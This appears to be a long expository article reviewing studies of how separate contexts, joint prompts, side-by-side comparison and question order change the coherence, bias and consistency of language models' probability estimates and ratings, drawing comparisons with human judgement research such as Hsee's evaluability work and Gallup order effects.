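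Like the arbitrage metric, the score treats probabilities as prices and measures the profit a trader could guarantee, but here the prices stay fixed and the trader can stake at most one unit in total. In one example, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 to the two combined. The first two add up to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the probability of the combined range. A trader can buy a third of a unit of each narrow range, sell a third of a unit of the combined range, and make 0.0111 whatever happens. The score is also the smallest number for which the model's probabilities can be made coherent without changing any of them by more than that number. Here, raising the first two by 0.0111 and lowering the third by 0.0111 removes the contradiction.

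GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weights model from OpenAI, had an average score of 0.0021 when each question had its own session. When one prompt contained all 14 questions, the score fell almost to zero. The remaining score was about as large as the error from rounding to four decimal places, which is at most 0.00005.

In two smaller groupings, incoherence fell when each prompt paired an event with its complement, but rose when each prompt paired two events where neither contained the other, such as two overlapping combinations of ranges. Both conditions put two questions in the prompt, so a second question helps only if it makes a useful rule visible. Complementary pairs still left some incoherence, presumably because a prompt containing "lowest range" and "not the lowest range" does nothing to align those answers with the answer for "lowest or highest range".

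Coherent answers are much easier to give when all 14 events are in one prompt. Once the model has chosen probabilities for three of the ranges, it can get the fourth by subtraction and the remaining ten answers by addition.

Random variation explains little of the baseline incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar asked every question five times, and 95% of the answers were identical all five times. Averaging the repeats reduced incoherence only modestly. Giving each separate session a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range also reduced incoherence, possibly because the sessions then started from the same figures. But shared text can also increase incoherence, as it did when every session's prompt included a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%.

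The grouping experiment used only GPT-OSS-120B, which had the lowest baseline incoherence score of the 15 models tested. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest, 0.1994, which was almost a hundred times greater. The experiment therefore shows that a joint prompt can remove a small amount of incoherence from a fairly coherent model, but not that it would fix a much less coherent one.

### Separate chats and a single chat

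In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked related questions one at a time rather than in a joint prompt, and compared separate chats with a single chat. Their 30 scenarios came from real forecasting questions about politics, markets and other events. Ten scenarios paired an event with its negation, ten used six thresholds for the same quantity, and ten paired two phrasings meant to be equivalent.

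In separate chats, almost every combination of model and rule produced violations in more than half the scenarios. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a Democrat a 50% chance of winning the 2028 US presidential election and gave "a candidate who is NOT a Democrat" 55%. It also gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass by a certain date, and an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. In a single chat, Gemini broke the rules in only 10% of the scenarios, and Gemma 4, an open-weights Google model, broke a rule in only one of the 30. Qwen 2.5, an older Alibaba model, also broke the rules much less often.

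Filbry and colleagues infer that models can apply elementary probability rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. The single-chat results support the first part, but the high violation rate in separate chats has other possible causes. The researchers counted even the smallest deviation as a violation and sampled answers at temperature 0.7, so a model that gives 0.60 to a question and 0.62 to an exact repeat would fail some tests through random variation alone. In a single chat, the model can see its first number and repeat it. This removes violations caused by random variation and sensitivity to wording, as well as those caused by any real incoherence.

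Some of the paired questions also differ in meaning. In one pair, one question is whether courts will "block" restrictions on postal ballots, and the other is whether courts will "strike down" those restrictions. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so giving the two questions different probabilities isn't necessarily a mistake. If a model gives both the same probability in a single chat, it may have failed to distinguish them.

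### Seeing both questions and having room to reason

Another experiment changed two things at once. In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) asked Gemma-2-9b, a small open-weights model, for the probabilities of 480 dice events and their complements, such as rolling a 5 and rolling any other number. When the two questions were in separate prompts and the model had to give an intuitive answer as a single number, the sum of the two probabilities differed from 1 by an average of 0.14. When both questions were in the same prompt and the model could reason before answering, the average difference was effectively zero.

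Either change could have caused the improvement. A model allowed to reason can work out in separate contexts that the chance of rolling a 5 is 1/6 and the chance of not rolling a 5 is 5/6. These answers sum to 1 because both are correct. To separate the causes, the researchers would also have needed to test separate prompts with reasoning and a joint prompt without it.

With both changes, the average squared error against the true probabilities fell from 0.093 to 0.07. Zhu and colleagues also tried dividing each of the two separate answers by their sum. This made the answers almost perfectly coherent, but the squared error was 0.101, no better than before. Making the answers add up to 1 therefore does not explain the gain in accuracy, which probably came from the reasoning.

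Filbry and colleagues' results fill in some of the missing comparisons, though with forecasts instead of dice. Qwen 2.5 has no reasoning mode, yet its violations fell when the questions shared a chat, so seeing the earlier question and answer can help without extended reasoning. Gemini and Gemma did reason but still had high violation rates in separate chats. Reasoning may help less with forecasts because an election, unlike a die roll, has no exact probability that a model could calculate in each chat.

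### When joint answers agree but fit the evidence less well

Answers can agree with one another and still fail to reflect other information in the prompt. In *Elicitation Matters*, Lei and Cooper (2026) gave six models a few points on an unknown curve and asked for its height at other locations. The pointwise condition used a separate prompt for each location, while the joint condition used one prompt for the whole list. The models answered without written reasoning.

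The joint answers formed more coherent curves, because the model could see the earlier values in its list as it wrote the later ones. But they fitted the evidence less well. For each predicted point, Lei and Cooper checked whether any curve of the type named in the prompt could pass through it and the two known points, and joint answers passed this test less often. Lei and Cooper attribute this to errors that carry over from one value to the next. If an early value is wrong, later values that fit smoothly with it will also be wrong.

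In some prompts, Lei and Cooper also warned that many different curves could fit the known points. With separate prompts, this warning widened the range of answers, especially where the curve was most uncertain, while an irrelevant warning about food had little effect. With a joint prompt, the relevant warning made much less difference. By analogy, a tester checking whether a model takes account of a warning that the polls are unreliable might see a clear effect in separate contexts and miss it in a joint prompt.

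When Lei and Cooper used the predictions to choose settings for another machine-learning program, separate prompts led to good settings faster than joint prompts in the early stages. The shared context may not explain the whole difference, because the joint prompt also required a structured list, while the separate prompts required a single number. Even though the model produced each separate answer without seeing the others, the answers often lined up along a plausible curve, which shows that answers from separate contexts can agree when the model has a strong default expectation.

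### Stable answers that are not logical

A conversation's history can also make answers more repeatable without making them more logical. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models a 120-statement personality questionnaire, either with each statement in a fresh context or with all of them in one conversation. The models rated how accurately each statement described them, from "Very Accurate" to "Very Inaccurate". The researchers repeated the questionnaire three times with changes that should not matter, such as listing the options in a different order.

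The conversation history generally made answers more stable. When the order of the options changed, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same rating all three times for 45% of the statements in fresh contexts and 91% in one conversation. Sandhan and colleagues found that earlier questions and answers serve as examples that the model follows when answering the next question. But when the wording of the instructions changed, the history lowered GPT-4-Turbo's agreement from 52.5% to 32.5%. The history also lowered agreement for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model they tested separately, from 64% to 14%.

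When the models rated pairs of related statements, they did well on pairs with similar meanings, such as "You take charge" and "You try to lead others". They did much worse on pairs with opposite meanings, such as "You distrust people" and "You trust what people say", where the two ratings should fall on opposite sides of the scale. A habit of repeating earlier ratings would produce this pattern, because repeating a rating is right only when the statements have similar meanings. A tester who checks only paraphrases in a shared context could mistake this habit for consistency, so tests should also include negations.

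Sandhan and colleagues tested how strongly the history influences answers by replacing all the earlier answers with option C, "Neither Accurate Nor Inaccurate", which the models had chosen only two or three times in 120. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo then chose it 30 to 35 times, while Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B switched to it completely. These models are long out of date, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still useful.

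### Derived and independent agreement

Suppose a model answers 0.62 to "Will X win the election?" and then, in the same conversation, answers 0.38 to "Will someone other than X win?" The model may have reached 0.38 independently by considering the other candidates' prospects, or it may have subtracted 0.62 from 1. If it subtracted, the two answers would have agreed just as well had the first been 0.05 or 0.95.

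People can also build coherent answers on an arbitrary starting point. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of several products for a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Students with numbers above the median offered between 57% and 107% more, depending on the product, than those below it. Yet their offers made sense relative to one another. For example, almost everyone offered more for a highly rated wine than for a lower-rated one.

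In another of their experiments, people listened to an unpleasant noise, and then some considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. They all then named the payment they would require for noises of various lengths. Both groups asked for more money for longer noises, but the 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40. Each participant's prices looked sensible on their own, and the arbitrariness appeared only when the researchers compared people who had started from different numbers.

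A model's first forecast need not be arbitrary in this way, since it may reflect considerable knowledge about the election. But if the model calculates its later answers from the first, their agreement is evidence that it can apply the rule, not further evidence for the first answer. A model that gives 0.62 and 0.50 in separate contexts, but 0.62 and 0.38 in one conversation, can evidently apply the rule when it sees the questions together. If it still gives 0.62 and 0.50 when it sees both, it has a more basic problem.

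Reversing the order of the questions can show whether the model's answers agree only because it derived the second from the first. Suppose that, in fresh contexts, the model gives 0.62 to "X wins" and 0.50 to "someone other than X wins", which together exceed 1 by 0.12. If it derives every second answer by subtracting the first from 1, a conversation that starts with X will produce 0.62 for X and 0.38 for the other candidates, while one that starts with the other candidates will produce 0.50 for both. Each conversation is coherent, but X's chance differs between them by the same 0.12. Similarly, Gemini's separate answers of 50% and 55% would give a Democrat either a 50% or a 45% chance, depending on which question came first.

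### Checking with a forced first answer

Testers can check this more directly by forcing the first answer, which means writing it into the model's turn before asking the second question. Repeating this with different numbers shows how far the second answer depends on the first. If the model answers 0.50 to "Will someone other than X win?" in a fresh context, the possible results include the following.

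| Forced answer to "Will X win?" | Second answer if fully derived | Second answer if fully independent | Second answer if halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A simple formula describes all three patterns. Let f be the forced answer, s the model's fresh-context answer to the second question, and y₂ its second answer in the shared context. Then

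y₂ = w × (1 − f) + (1 − w) × s

where w is the weight on derivation, from 0 (independent) to 1 (derived). If a forced answer of 0.30 leads to a second answer of 0.64, then 0.64 = 0.70w + 0.50(1 − w), so w is 0.7. With several forced answers, the tester can plot y₂ against f and estimate w from the slope, which should be −w. Each forced answer needs several repeats, since random variation could otherwise look like a small effect.

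The tester should include the model's own fresh-context answer among the forced values, along with other values plausible for the election. If the history contains 0.90 as the answer for a candidate with little support, the model may treat that number as a mistake and correct it. The two answers will then not sum to 1, but this incoherence is a good sign, because the model has used its information about the election instead of staying consistent with a bad number.

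Testers can use a paraphrase as a control. After a forced answer of 0.30 to "Will X win the election?", the tester can ask "Is X going to be elected?" in one set of conversations and "Will someone other than X win?" in another. A model that applies the rule that the probabilities of an event and its negation sum to 1 will give 0.30 to the paraphrase and 0.70 to the negation, while a model that repeats numbers from the history will give 0.30 to both. Sandhan and colleagues' results on opposite statements suggest that models will repeat the number. If the second answers stay close to the model's fresh-context answers whatever the forced value, agreement in an ordinary conversation is evidence that the model's separate estimates are consistent.

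## When side-by-side comparison widens the difference between judgements

When a model sees related probability questions together, its answers are usually more consistent, because the rule that connects them is easier to notice. But no rule of arithmetic connects one item's rating for how good, large or polite it is to another's. Showing the model a second item mainly gives it something to compare the first with, and the comparison can exaggerate a small difference or even reverse which item scores higher.

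### Different standards for 9 and 221

Birnbaum's 1999 experiment is a well-known warning about comparing judgements made separately. One group rated the size of the number 9 and another rated 221, both on a scale from 1 ("very very small") to 10 ("very very large"). The number 9 got the higher rating, though presumably nobody believed that 9 was larger than 221. Birnbaum argued that the two numbers made people think of different comparison sets, so the groups differed in their standard as well as in the number they rated. According to Lambdin and Shaffer, Birnbaum thought researchers should abandon between-subjects designs for subjective judgements.

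Later experiments found a different cause for the original result. Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019), in *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, repeated the experiment with the same scale and got average ratings of 6.10 for 9 and 4.51 for 221. But when people answered by moving a slider with no numbers on it, the order reversed, with averages of 2.61 for 9 and 3.79 for 221. It also reversed on a scale from 1 to 1,000, where 9 averaged 29 and 221 averaged 218. On the original scale, more than half of those who saw the number 9 answered 9. They may have taken "10 = very very large" to be about the number 10 rather than a rating of 10. People who saw 221 could not make the same mistake, because 221 is not on the scale.

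Leong and colleagues did find support for Birnbaum's general argument. With a separate group rating each number on the slider, people rated 9 larger than 009 (2.43 against 1.94) and −2 larger than 2 (2.37 against 1.58). The leading zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers, and the minus sign suggests a range that includes negative numbers. Leong and colleagues warn that it is hard to predict which items will bring different standards to mind, since 9 and 221 had seemed plausible candidates.

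### Different standards in fresh contexts

The same objection can apply to a language model, because a fresh context also presents one item alone. Suppose X is a city councillor running for mayor and Y is a senator running for president. A model asked in separate contexts to rate each candidate's experience from 1 to 10 might give X an 8 by the standards of mayoral candidates and Y a 6 by the standards of presidential candidates. In a joint prompt, it might rate Y as more experienced. The model has not contradicted itself if it used different standards for the two separate ratings.

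Probabilities are less open to this objection. A probability of 0.62 means the same thing in a mayoral election as in a presidential one. If a model gives 0.62 to "X wins" and 0.50 to "someone other than X wins", the two add up to 1.12, and a different comparison set does not justify the excess over 1. The objection is stronger if the tester accepts answers in words, since "quite likely" may mean a lower chance for an outsider than for a favourite.

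The tester can keep the standard constant by defining the scale the same way in every context, for example by stating that 10 means as experienced as any politician in the country. The context is still fresh, because the definition doesn't mention the other candidate. It is also sensible to avoid scales that overlap with numbers in the question, because a model asked to rate nine years in office from 1 to 10 might copy the 9, as many of Leong and colleagues' participants did.

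### How comparison can reverse a preference

Comparison can also change how much each feature of an item counts. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996), 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in the last two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written only 10 but had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one, and all named the salary they would pay. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reports the average offers.

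| What each student saw | 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | 10 programs, grade average 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Both candidates | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| One candidate | $26,800 | $32,700 |

Students who saw both candidates offered the more experienced one $2,000 more. Among students who saw only one candidate, those who saw the more experienced one offered $5,900 less than those who saw the other. The $2,000 difference could easily be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the change between the two designs.

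Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. The students knew what a grade average of 4.9 meant at their own university, but most had little idea whether 10 programs was a lot. Seeing 70 next to 10 gave them a way to tell. Attributes that are hard to judge alone therefore gain more weight in a comparison than attributes that are easy to judge.

If this is right, giving people information about the difficult attribute should remove the reversal even when they see only one item. Hsee tested this by asking 202 students how much they would pay for two CD players. One held 5 discs and had 0.003% distortion, and the other held 20 discs and had 0.01% distortion. Lower distortion means better sound. In half the conditions, Hsee also told students that distortion in most players ranges from 0.002% to 0.012%.

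| Range of distortion given? | What each student saw | Player with better sound | Player with more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Both players | $228 | $204 |
| No | One player | $212 | $256 |
| Yes | Both players | $222 | $186 |
| Yes | One player | $222 | $177 |

Students who knew the range preferred the player with better sound in both designs. The same method would work with a model whose ratings reverse between separate contexts and a joint prompt. The tester can add the typical range to each separate context and check whether the reversal disappears.

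A reversal can occur even if preferences are stable. Leong and colleagues point to research suggesting that people treat the items they see as a sample of what is normal. Someone who sees only the candidate with 10 programs might assume that 10 is typical, then change that belief on seeing a candidate with 70. The two designs would then produce different salaries because they gave people different information about programmers.

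Separate judgements can also be too similar. Hsee and colleagues cite a survey in which different groups said how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. They probably varied so little because people couldn't tell whether a given number of birds was large or small.

### Dialect bias in separate and side-by-side ratings

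Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, compared the two designs on 2,019 pairs of tweets. One tweet in each pair was in African-American Vernacular English (AAVE), and the other expressed the same intent in Standard American English (SAE). Paid annotators had written the SAE versions. Three models, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits. The traits formed six opposing pairs:

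- intelligence and stupidity
- calmness and aggression
- sophistication and unsophistication
- politeness and rudeness
- articulation and incoherence
- determination and laziness

The models rated each tweet alone in one condition and both tweets in a pair side by side in the other. The researchers ran each rating five times and used the most common score, which should reduce random variation. They treated differences between the ratings in a pair as evidence of bias because both tweets had the same intent.

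Their main measure was an effect size called Cohen's d. For each trait, they subtracted the AAVE tweet's score from the SAE tweet's score, then divided the average difference by the standard deviation of the differences. If SAE tweets scored 0.3 points higher on average and the standard deviation was 0.5, d would be 0.6. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

The models already favoured SAE when they rated each tweet on its own. For articulation, d was about 0.59 to 0.69 across the three models. Incoherence and unsophistication also had effects larger than 0.5, with AAVE tweets scoring higher on both. The effect for determination was below 0.2 in every model and was not statistically significant in Llama-3.1-8B.

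Most of the differences grew in side-by-side comparison. DeepSeek-V3's effect sizes rose by 51.78% on average, and the share of its traits with an effect above 0.5 rose from 67% to 91%, with determination the only exception. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini also showed larger differences on most traits.

A rise in d could be misleading, because it can also come from the differences becoming less variable. In the example above, if the average difference stayed at 0.3 but the standard deviation fell to 0.4, d would increase from 0.6 to 0.75. Kondapally and colleagues therefore also measured the average size of the difference between the two scores, ignoring its direction. This generally increased too, so lower variability does not explain the whole result.

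They suggest that comparison makes subtle differences more noticeable. When two tweets have the same intent, dialect is one of the few differences between them. The model also has to give two sets of ratings, which may suggest that the ratings should differ.

When shown both tweets, the models did not give them equal ratings, as people might if they guessed that the study was about prejudice and wanted to make a good impression (socially desirable answering). In side-by-side prompts, naming the dialects made the differences even larger for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini. When tweets appeared alone, naming the dialect reduced the effect sizes for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

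Other Llama variants also generally favoured SAE in their ratings, but side-by-side presentation did not consistently increase this bias when the prompt left the dialects unnamed. The study therefore shows that comparison can amplify dialect bias, but not that it does so in every model. The three main models date from 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

Kondapally and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training Llama-3.1-8B to give both tweets in a pair the score it had originally given the SAE tweet alone. After training, the effect sizes fell for six of the 12 traits when the model rated tweets alone. The effect sizes rose for eight traits when it rated tweets side by side, an increase that testing only on separate tweets would have missed.

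### Judges that score answers singly or in pairs

Developers often use a language model to judge other models' answers. The judge can score each answer alone, or it can compare two answers and choose the better one. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the two methods conflicted for 23.32% of pairs when Llama-3.1-70B was the judge. They counted a conflict if the answer with the higher score did not win the comparison, or if two answers had equal scores but one of them won.

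Wang and colleagues attribute much of this to coarse scales. Suppose a judge's most likely score for each of two answers is 4 out of 5, with a probability of 0.6. The remaining 0.4 is on 5 for the first answer and on 3 for the second, so the average scores are 4.4 and 3.6. With a finer scale and averages like these, the conflict rate fell to 14.89%. At least some of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from how the researchers recorded the scores.

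Pairwise judgements can also contradict one another. A judge may prefer answer A to B and B to C, but prefer C to A. In Wang and colleagues' tests, judgements contradicted one another in this way, or in a related way involving ties, for 15.22% of the groups of answers.

In two other studies, ties were common when the judge scored answers singly and rare when it compared them, but their findings seem to favour different methods. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) found that comparisons make judges more vulnerable to irrelevant differences in style. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that comparisons reveal real differences that single scores miss.

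| Study | Answers | Ties with single scores | Ties in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues | Equal on the quality being judged | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Landesberg | Mostly different in quality | 59.8% | 3.9% |

Tripathi and colleagues generated answers that followed all of a prompt's formatting instructions, then made versions that were more assertive, wordier or more flattering. They told the judges to consider only whether an answer followed the instructions and allowed them to declare a tie. The correct verdict was therefore a tie, but the judges rarely chose one when they saw both answers.

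In a second experiment, Tripathi and colleagues took existing pairs of chatbot answers, rewrote the one the judge had ranked lower to add one of the same three styles, and asked the judge again. The rewritten answer became the preferred one in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers side by side, but in only about 9% when it scored each answer separately. Separate scores were therefore more stable, but not necessarily more accurate, because a judge that gives almost every answer the same score is also stable.

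Landesberg's results show that a judge can often pick the better of two answers with tied scores when it sees them side by side. The judge, GPT-5, scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. In 3,662 pairs, it gave both answers the same score when it scored them singly, although one had a higher reference rating in the study. When GPT-5 compared these answers side by side, it chose one in 97.9% of cases, and its verdicts were 78.5% accurate. Accuracy rose from 66.3% when the gap in quality was small to 94.1% when it was large.

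The two studies are compatible. A judge that sees two answers will usually prefer one, whether or not the difference matters. This helps when one answer is better but does harm when they are equally good, so a low tie rate is not enough to show that a judge is accurate. Including some pairs known to be equally good would show how often the judge prefers one answer without good reason.

### Rating items alone and ranking them

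Judging options side by side can prevent obvious mistakes. Hsee (1998) asked people how much they would pay for a serving of ice cream. Those who saw only one serving offered more for 7 ounces in an overfilled 5-ounce cup than for 8 ounces in an underfilled 10-ounce cup. Those who saw both offered more for the 8 ounces.

But Hsee and colleagues also describe how comparison could mislead someone buying loudspeakers. In the shop, the buyer might notice that an ugly pair sounds slightly better than an attractive pair, and choose the ugly one. At home, without the other pair to listen to, the buyer may notice only that the speakers are ugly. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, calls the conclusion that joint evaluation is more reliable "far too simple".

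Separate contexts measure how a model rates items that arrive one at a time, while a joint prompt measures how it compares them, so neither design reveals the model's true judgement by default. If a company used DeepSeek-V3 to rank a shortlist of job applicants, a test with separate ratings could underestimate its dialect bias. A side-by-side test could overestimate that bias for a website that used the model to score posts individually.

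In Landesberg's study, a judge picked the better of two answers more often when it compared them directly than when it scored each one separately. On a scale where 0% is random choice and 100% is always choosing the better answer, direct comparison achieved 61.2% and separate scoring achieved 21.1%. The sample included 500 pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised these figures, but both methods judged the same pairs.

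*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons responsible for most of a judge's measured inconsistency often matter least for recovering the correct ranking. If two answers are almost equally good, ranking them in the wrong order does little harm. Reporting conflicts separately for close pairs and for pairs with a clear difference in quality would show whether the judge is making serious mistakes.

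## How one answer changes the next answer to a different question

In sequential questioning, the model answers one question before it reads the next, whereas in a side-by-side comparison it sees both items before judging either. An earlier answer in the sequence can affect a later one even when the questions are about different things. Pollsters have measured such effects in people for decades.

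### Clinton and Gore in 1997

In September 1997, the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half the respondents about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) gives the share who said yes.

| | Asked first | Asked second |
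|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Gore's rating was 18 points higher than Clinton's when each man was asked about first, but only 3 points higher when each was asked about second. Each man's rating moved towards the other's, which survey researchers call assimilation. They call it contrast when a later answer moves away from an earlier one. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes a telephone survey of 913 adults in Oregon and 786 in Idaho. Their answers about the state's economy changed when the question followed a similar one about the local economy. One explanation, "subtraction", is that people who have just described the local economy may take the next question to be about the rest of the state, so their answers could change even though their opinions have not.

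The Gallup poll shows that question order affects answers, but it can't separate the effect of the earlier question from the effect of the earlier answer, because everyone who heard the Clinton question first had also answered it before hearing about Gore. With a model, the tester can separate the two by keeping the earlier question and changing only the answer.

### The Socratic effect

An earlier question can also make later answers more logical. In 1960, the psychologist William McGuire reported an experiment in which people rated how likely various statements were to be true. Some of the statements formed logical arguments but were scattered through the questionnaire. When the same people rated the statements again a week later, their answers were more logically consistent. McGuire called this the Socratic effect, after Socrates, who exposed contradictions in people's beliefs by asking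 them questions.

Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.8 to "Turnout will be high", 0.9 to "If turnout is high, X will win", and 0.5 to "X will win". The first two answers imply that X's chance is at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. Answering the questions brings the three beliefs to mind together, so the person may give X a higher chance next time, even though nobody points out the mistake.

A model can't show this effect across fresh contexts, because they don't contain the earlier questions and answers. It can within one conversation, and the Socratic effect and assimilation then predict opposite results when the second question negates the first. If the model has just said that X will probably win, the Socratic effect should lower the probability it gives for "Will someone other than X win?", while assimilation should raise it.

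### The QQ equality

Order effects in polls follow a surprising pattern. Call the two questions A and B, and let p_AB(yes, no) be the probability of answering yes and then no when A comes first. Define p_BA in the same way for the order in which B comes first. The difference between the two orders in the chance that the answers disagree is

q = [p_AB(yes, no) + p_AB(no, yes)] − [p_BA(yes, no) + p_BA(no, yes)]

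The quantum question (QQ) equality is the prediction that q = 0. In the Gallup poll, changing the question order moved the ratings by 7 and 8 points, but Kang reports that the chance of a respondent giving different answers about the two men was nearly the same in both orders (0.221 and 0.225). Probability theory alone does not require the two chances to be equal, because different people answered in each order.

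The equality follows from a model of question order that Wang and Busemeyer (2013) developed using the mathematics of quantum physics, in which the order of two measurements can affect their results. Wang does not claim that the brain is a quantum computer. Zheng Joyce Wang and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on 70 national surveys of 651 to 3,006 participants each and on two laboratory experiments, and found strong support for it. According to Inside Science, as the theory predicted, the pattern did not appear in a survey that put a third question between the two.

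A much simpler process can also satisfy the equality. Suppose people repeat their first answer 40% of the time, and otherwise answer the second question as if it had come first. Using the poll's first-position ratings, the second-position ratings would be

- Gore: 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.68 = 0.608
- Clinton: 0.4 × 0.68 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.572

These are very close to the actual 60% and 57%. The two answers can differ only when the person does not repeat the first answer, so the chance of disagreement is 0.6 × (0.50 × 0.32 + 0.50 × 0.68), or 0.30. It is the same whichever question comes first. Kang proves that this kind of repetition always satisfies the equality.

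The poll's chance of disagreement was lower than 0.30, presumably because people who trusted one of the two men tended to trust the other. Repetition is compatible with this too. Kang shows that if several groups each satisfy the equality, so does a population that mixes them in the same proportions for both question orders.

However, repetition does not explain the surveys as a whole. It predicts a larger order effect when the two first-position ratings are further apart, but Kang notes that the correlation in the human data was only 0.04. The example still shows that satisfying the equality is not enough to identify the process behind the answers.

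### A test on near-certain answers

Kang tested the equality on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weights model from Alibaba, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten pairs came from historical surveys, three were survey pairs with the names swapped to check for memorised results, and five were new. Kang read the model's probabilities for the first answer, then wrote each of the two possible answers into the model's turn and read the probabilities for the second answer after each one. Multiplying the probability of each first answer by the probability of the second answer that follows it gives the probability of every pair of answers without sampling.

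With a tolerance of 0.02, the model satisfied the equality on five pairs and violated it on 13. But on 17 of the 18 pairs its answers were nearly deterministic, meaning it gave one answer a probability above 0.99 in more than half of the measurements. When asked to answer as a survey respondent, it was still nearly deterministic on seven of eight pairs.

If a model's answers are certain, q can't be used to draw conclusions about the mechanism behind them. The chance that the answers disagree is then either 0 or 1 in each order, so q can only be 0, 1 or −1. A model that says no to everything satisfies the equality, and so does one that always repeats its first answer. Such a model could also fit the quantum account. A violation is also hard to interpret, because a single answer that changes with the order can move q from 0 to 1.

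Some results also depended on how the options were labeled. For 13 of the pairs, the model had to choose between options marked A and B, and Kang used both assignments of labels equally often (counterbalancing). Swapping the labels changed the verdict on four of these pairs. On one pair, q was −0.56 with one assignment and 0.92 with the other, so the average, 0.18, was far from both values.

The human surveys also involved thousands of people with different opinions, whereas repeated runs all come from one model. Kang suggests using several personas or models to introduce real differences, and checking that answers vary enough before treating token probabilities as survey results.

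### Changing only the first answer

*Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) avoided part of this problem by using a measure that still registers changes when answers are nearly certain. Armstrong tested 22 open-weights models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, with 0.5 billion to 73 billion parameters. The test had six yes-or-no questions about each of 120 activities, foods, animals and social groups. The questions about chess included "Is chess a sport?", "Is chess a game?" and "Is chess dangerous?" Pairing each question with every other question about the same item, in both orders, gives 30 pairs per item and 3,600 in total.

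In each conversation, Armstrong used the system prompt to tell the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking a short opinion survey. Armstrong then asked the first question, wrote either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and asked the second question. The two versions of a conversation differed only in that token, so any difference in the second answer had to come from the forced answer. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of self-commitment, which the Gallup poll could not do.

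Armstrong measured the second answer in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of yes divided by the probability of no. He defined the coupling of a pair as

coupling = (log-odds of yes after a first "Yes") − (log-odds of yes after a first "No")

If the model says yes to the second question with probability 0.60 after answering "Yes" to the first and 0.40 after answering "No", the coupling is ln(0.60/0.40) − ln(0.40/0.60), or about 0.81. The coupling is positive when the model is more likely to say yes to the second question after "Yes" than after "No", and negative when it is less likely.

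Log-odds are sensitive to small changes near certainty. A shift from 0.990 to 0.999 gives a coupling of 2.3, although almost no sampled answers would change. This matters because in about two-thirds of the pairs that Armstrong sorted by confidence, the instruction-tuned models gave their answer to the second question a probability of at least 0.99 when they answered it alone. (Instruction tuning is the further training that turns a text predictor, or base model, into an assistant.)

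Changing the first answer still moved the probability of yes on the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the 22 models, and by an average of 71 points in the other, Qwen3-0.6B. Armstrong always asked two different questions, so these results do not show whether a model would give the same answer if asked the same question again.

### A shared direction inside the model

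Armstrong also looked for the cause inside the models. At each layer, a model represents every token as a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. For each question, Armstrong subtracted the vector for a "No" answer from the vector for a "Yes" answer. He calls the result the question's commitment direction.

If two questions had similar commitment directions, a yes to one tended to make a yes to the other more likely. The rank correlation between the similarity of the directions and the size of this effect ranged from 0.43 to 0.85 across models, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. The relationship weakened but remained after Armstrong controlled for similarity in the questions' wording and in the model's internal state before it answered.

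He then averaged the directions from many questions to get one direction for each model. To remove it, he set every token's position along that direction to the same value across a range of layers, which erased the difference between "Yes" and "No" along it. This left at most 17% of the coupling in any model, while removing a random direction from the instruction-tuned models left at least 75%.

This is strong evidence that most of the effect passes through the shared direction. But part of the direction apparently also represents a general tendency to say yes or no, because removing it changed answers to questions asked alone. Even in the version of the procedure that did the least damage to the models' general abilities, three of the 19 instruction-tuned models reversed between 22% and 40% of those answers. A tester who only wants an answer without carry-over is better off using a fresh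 context, which does not require access to the model's internals.

### When a yes makes the next yes less likely

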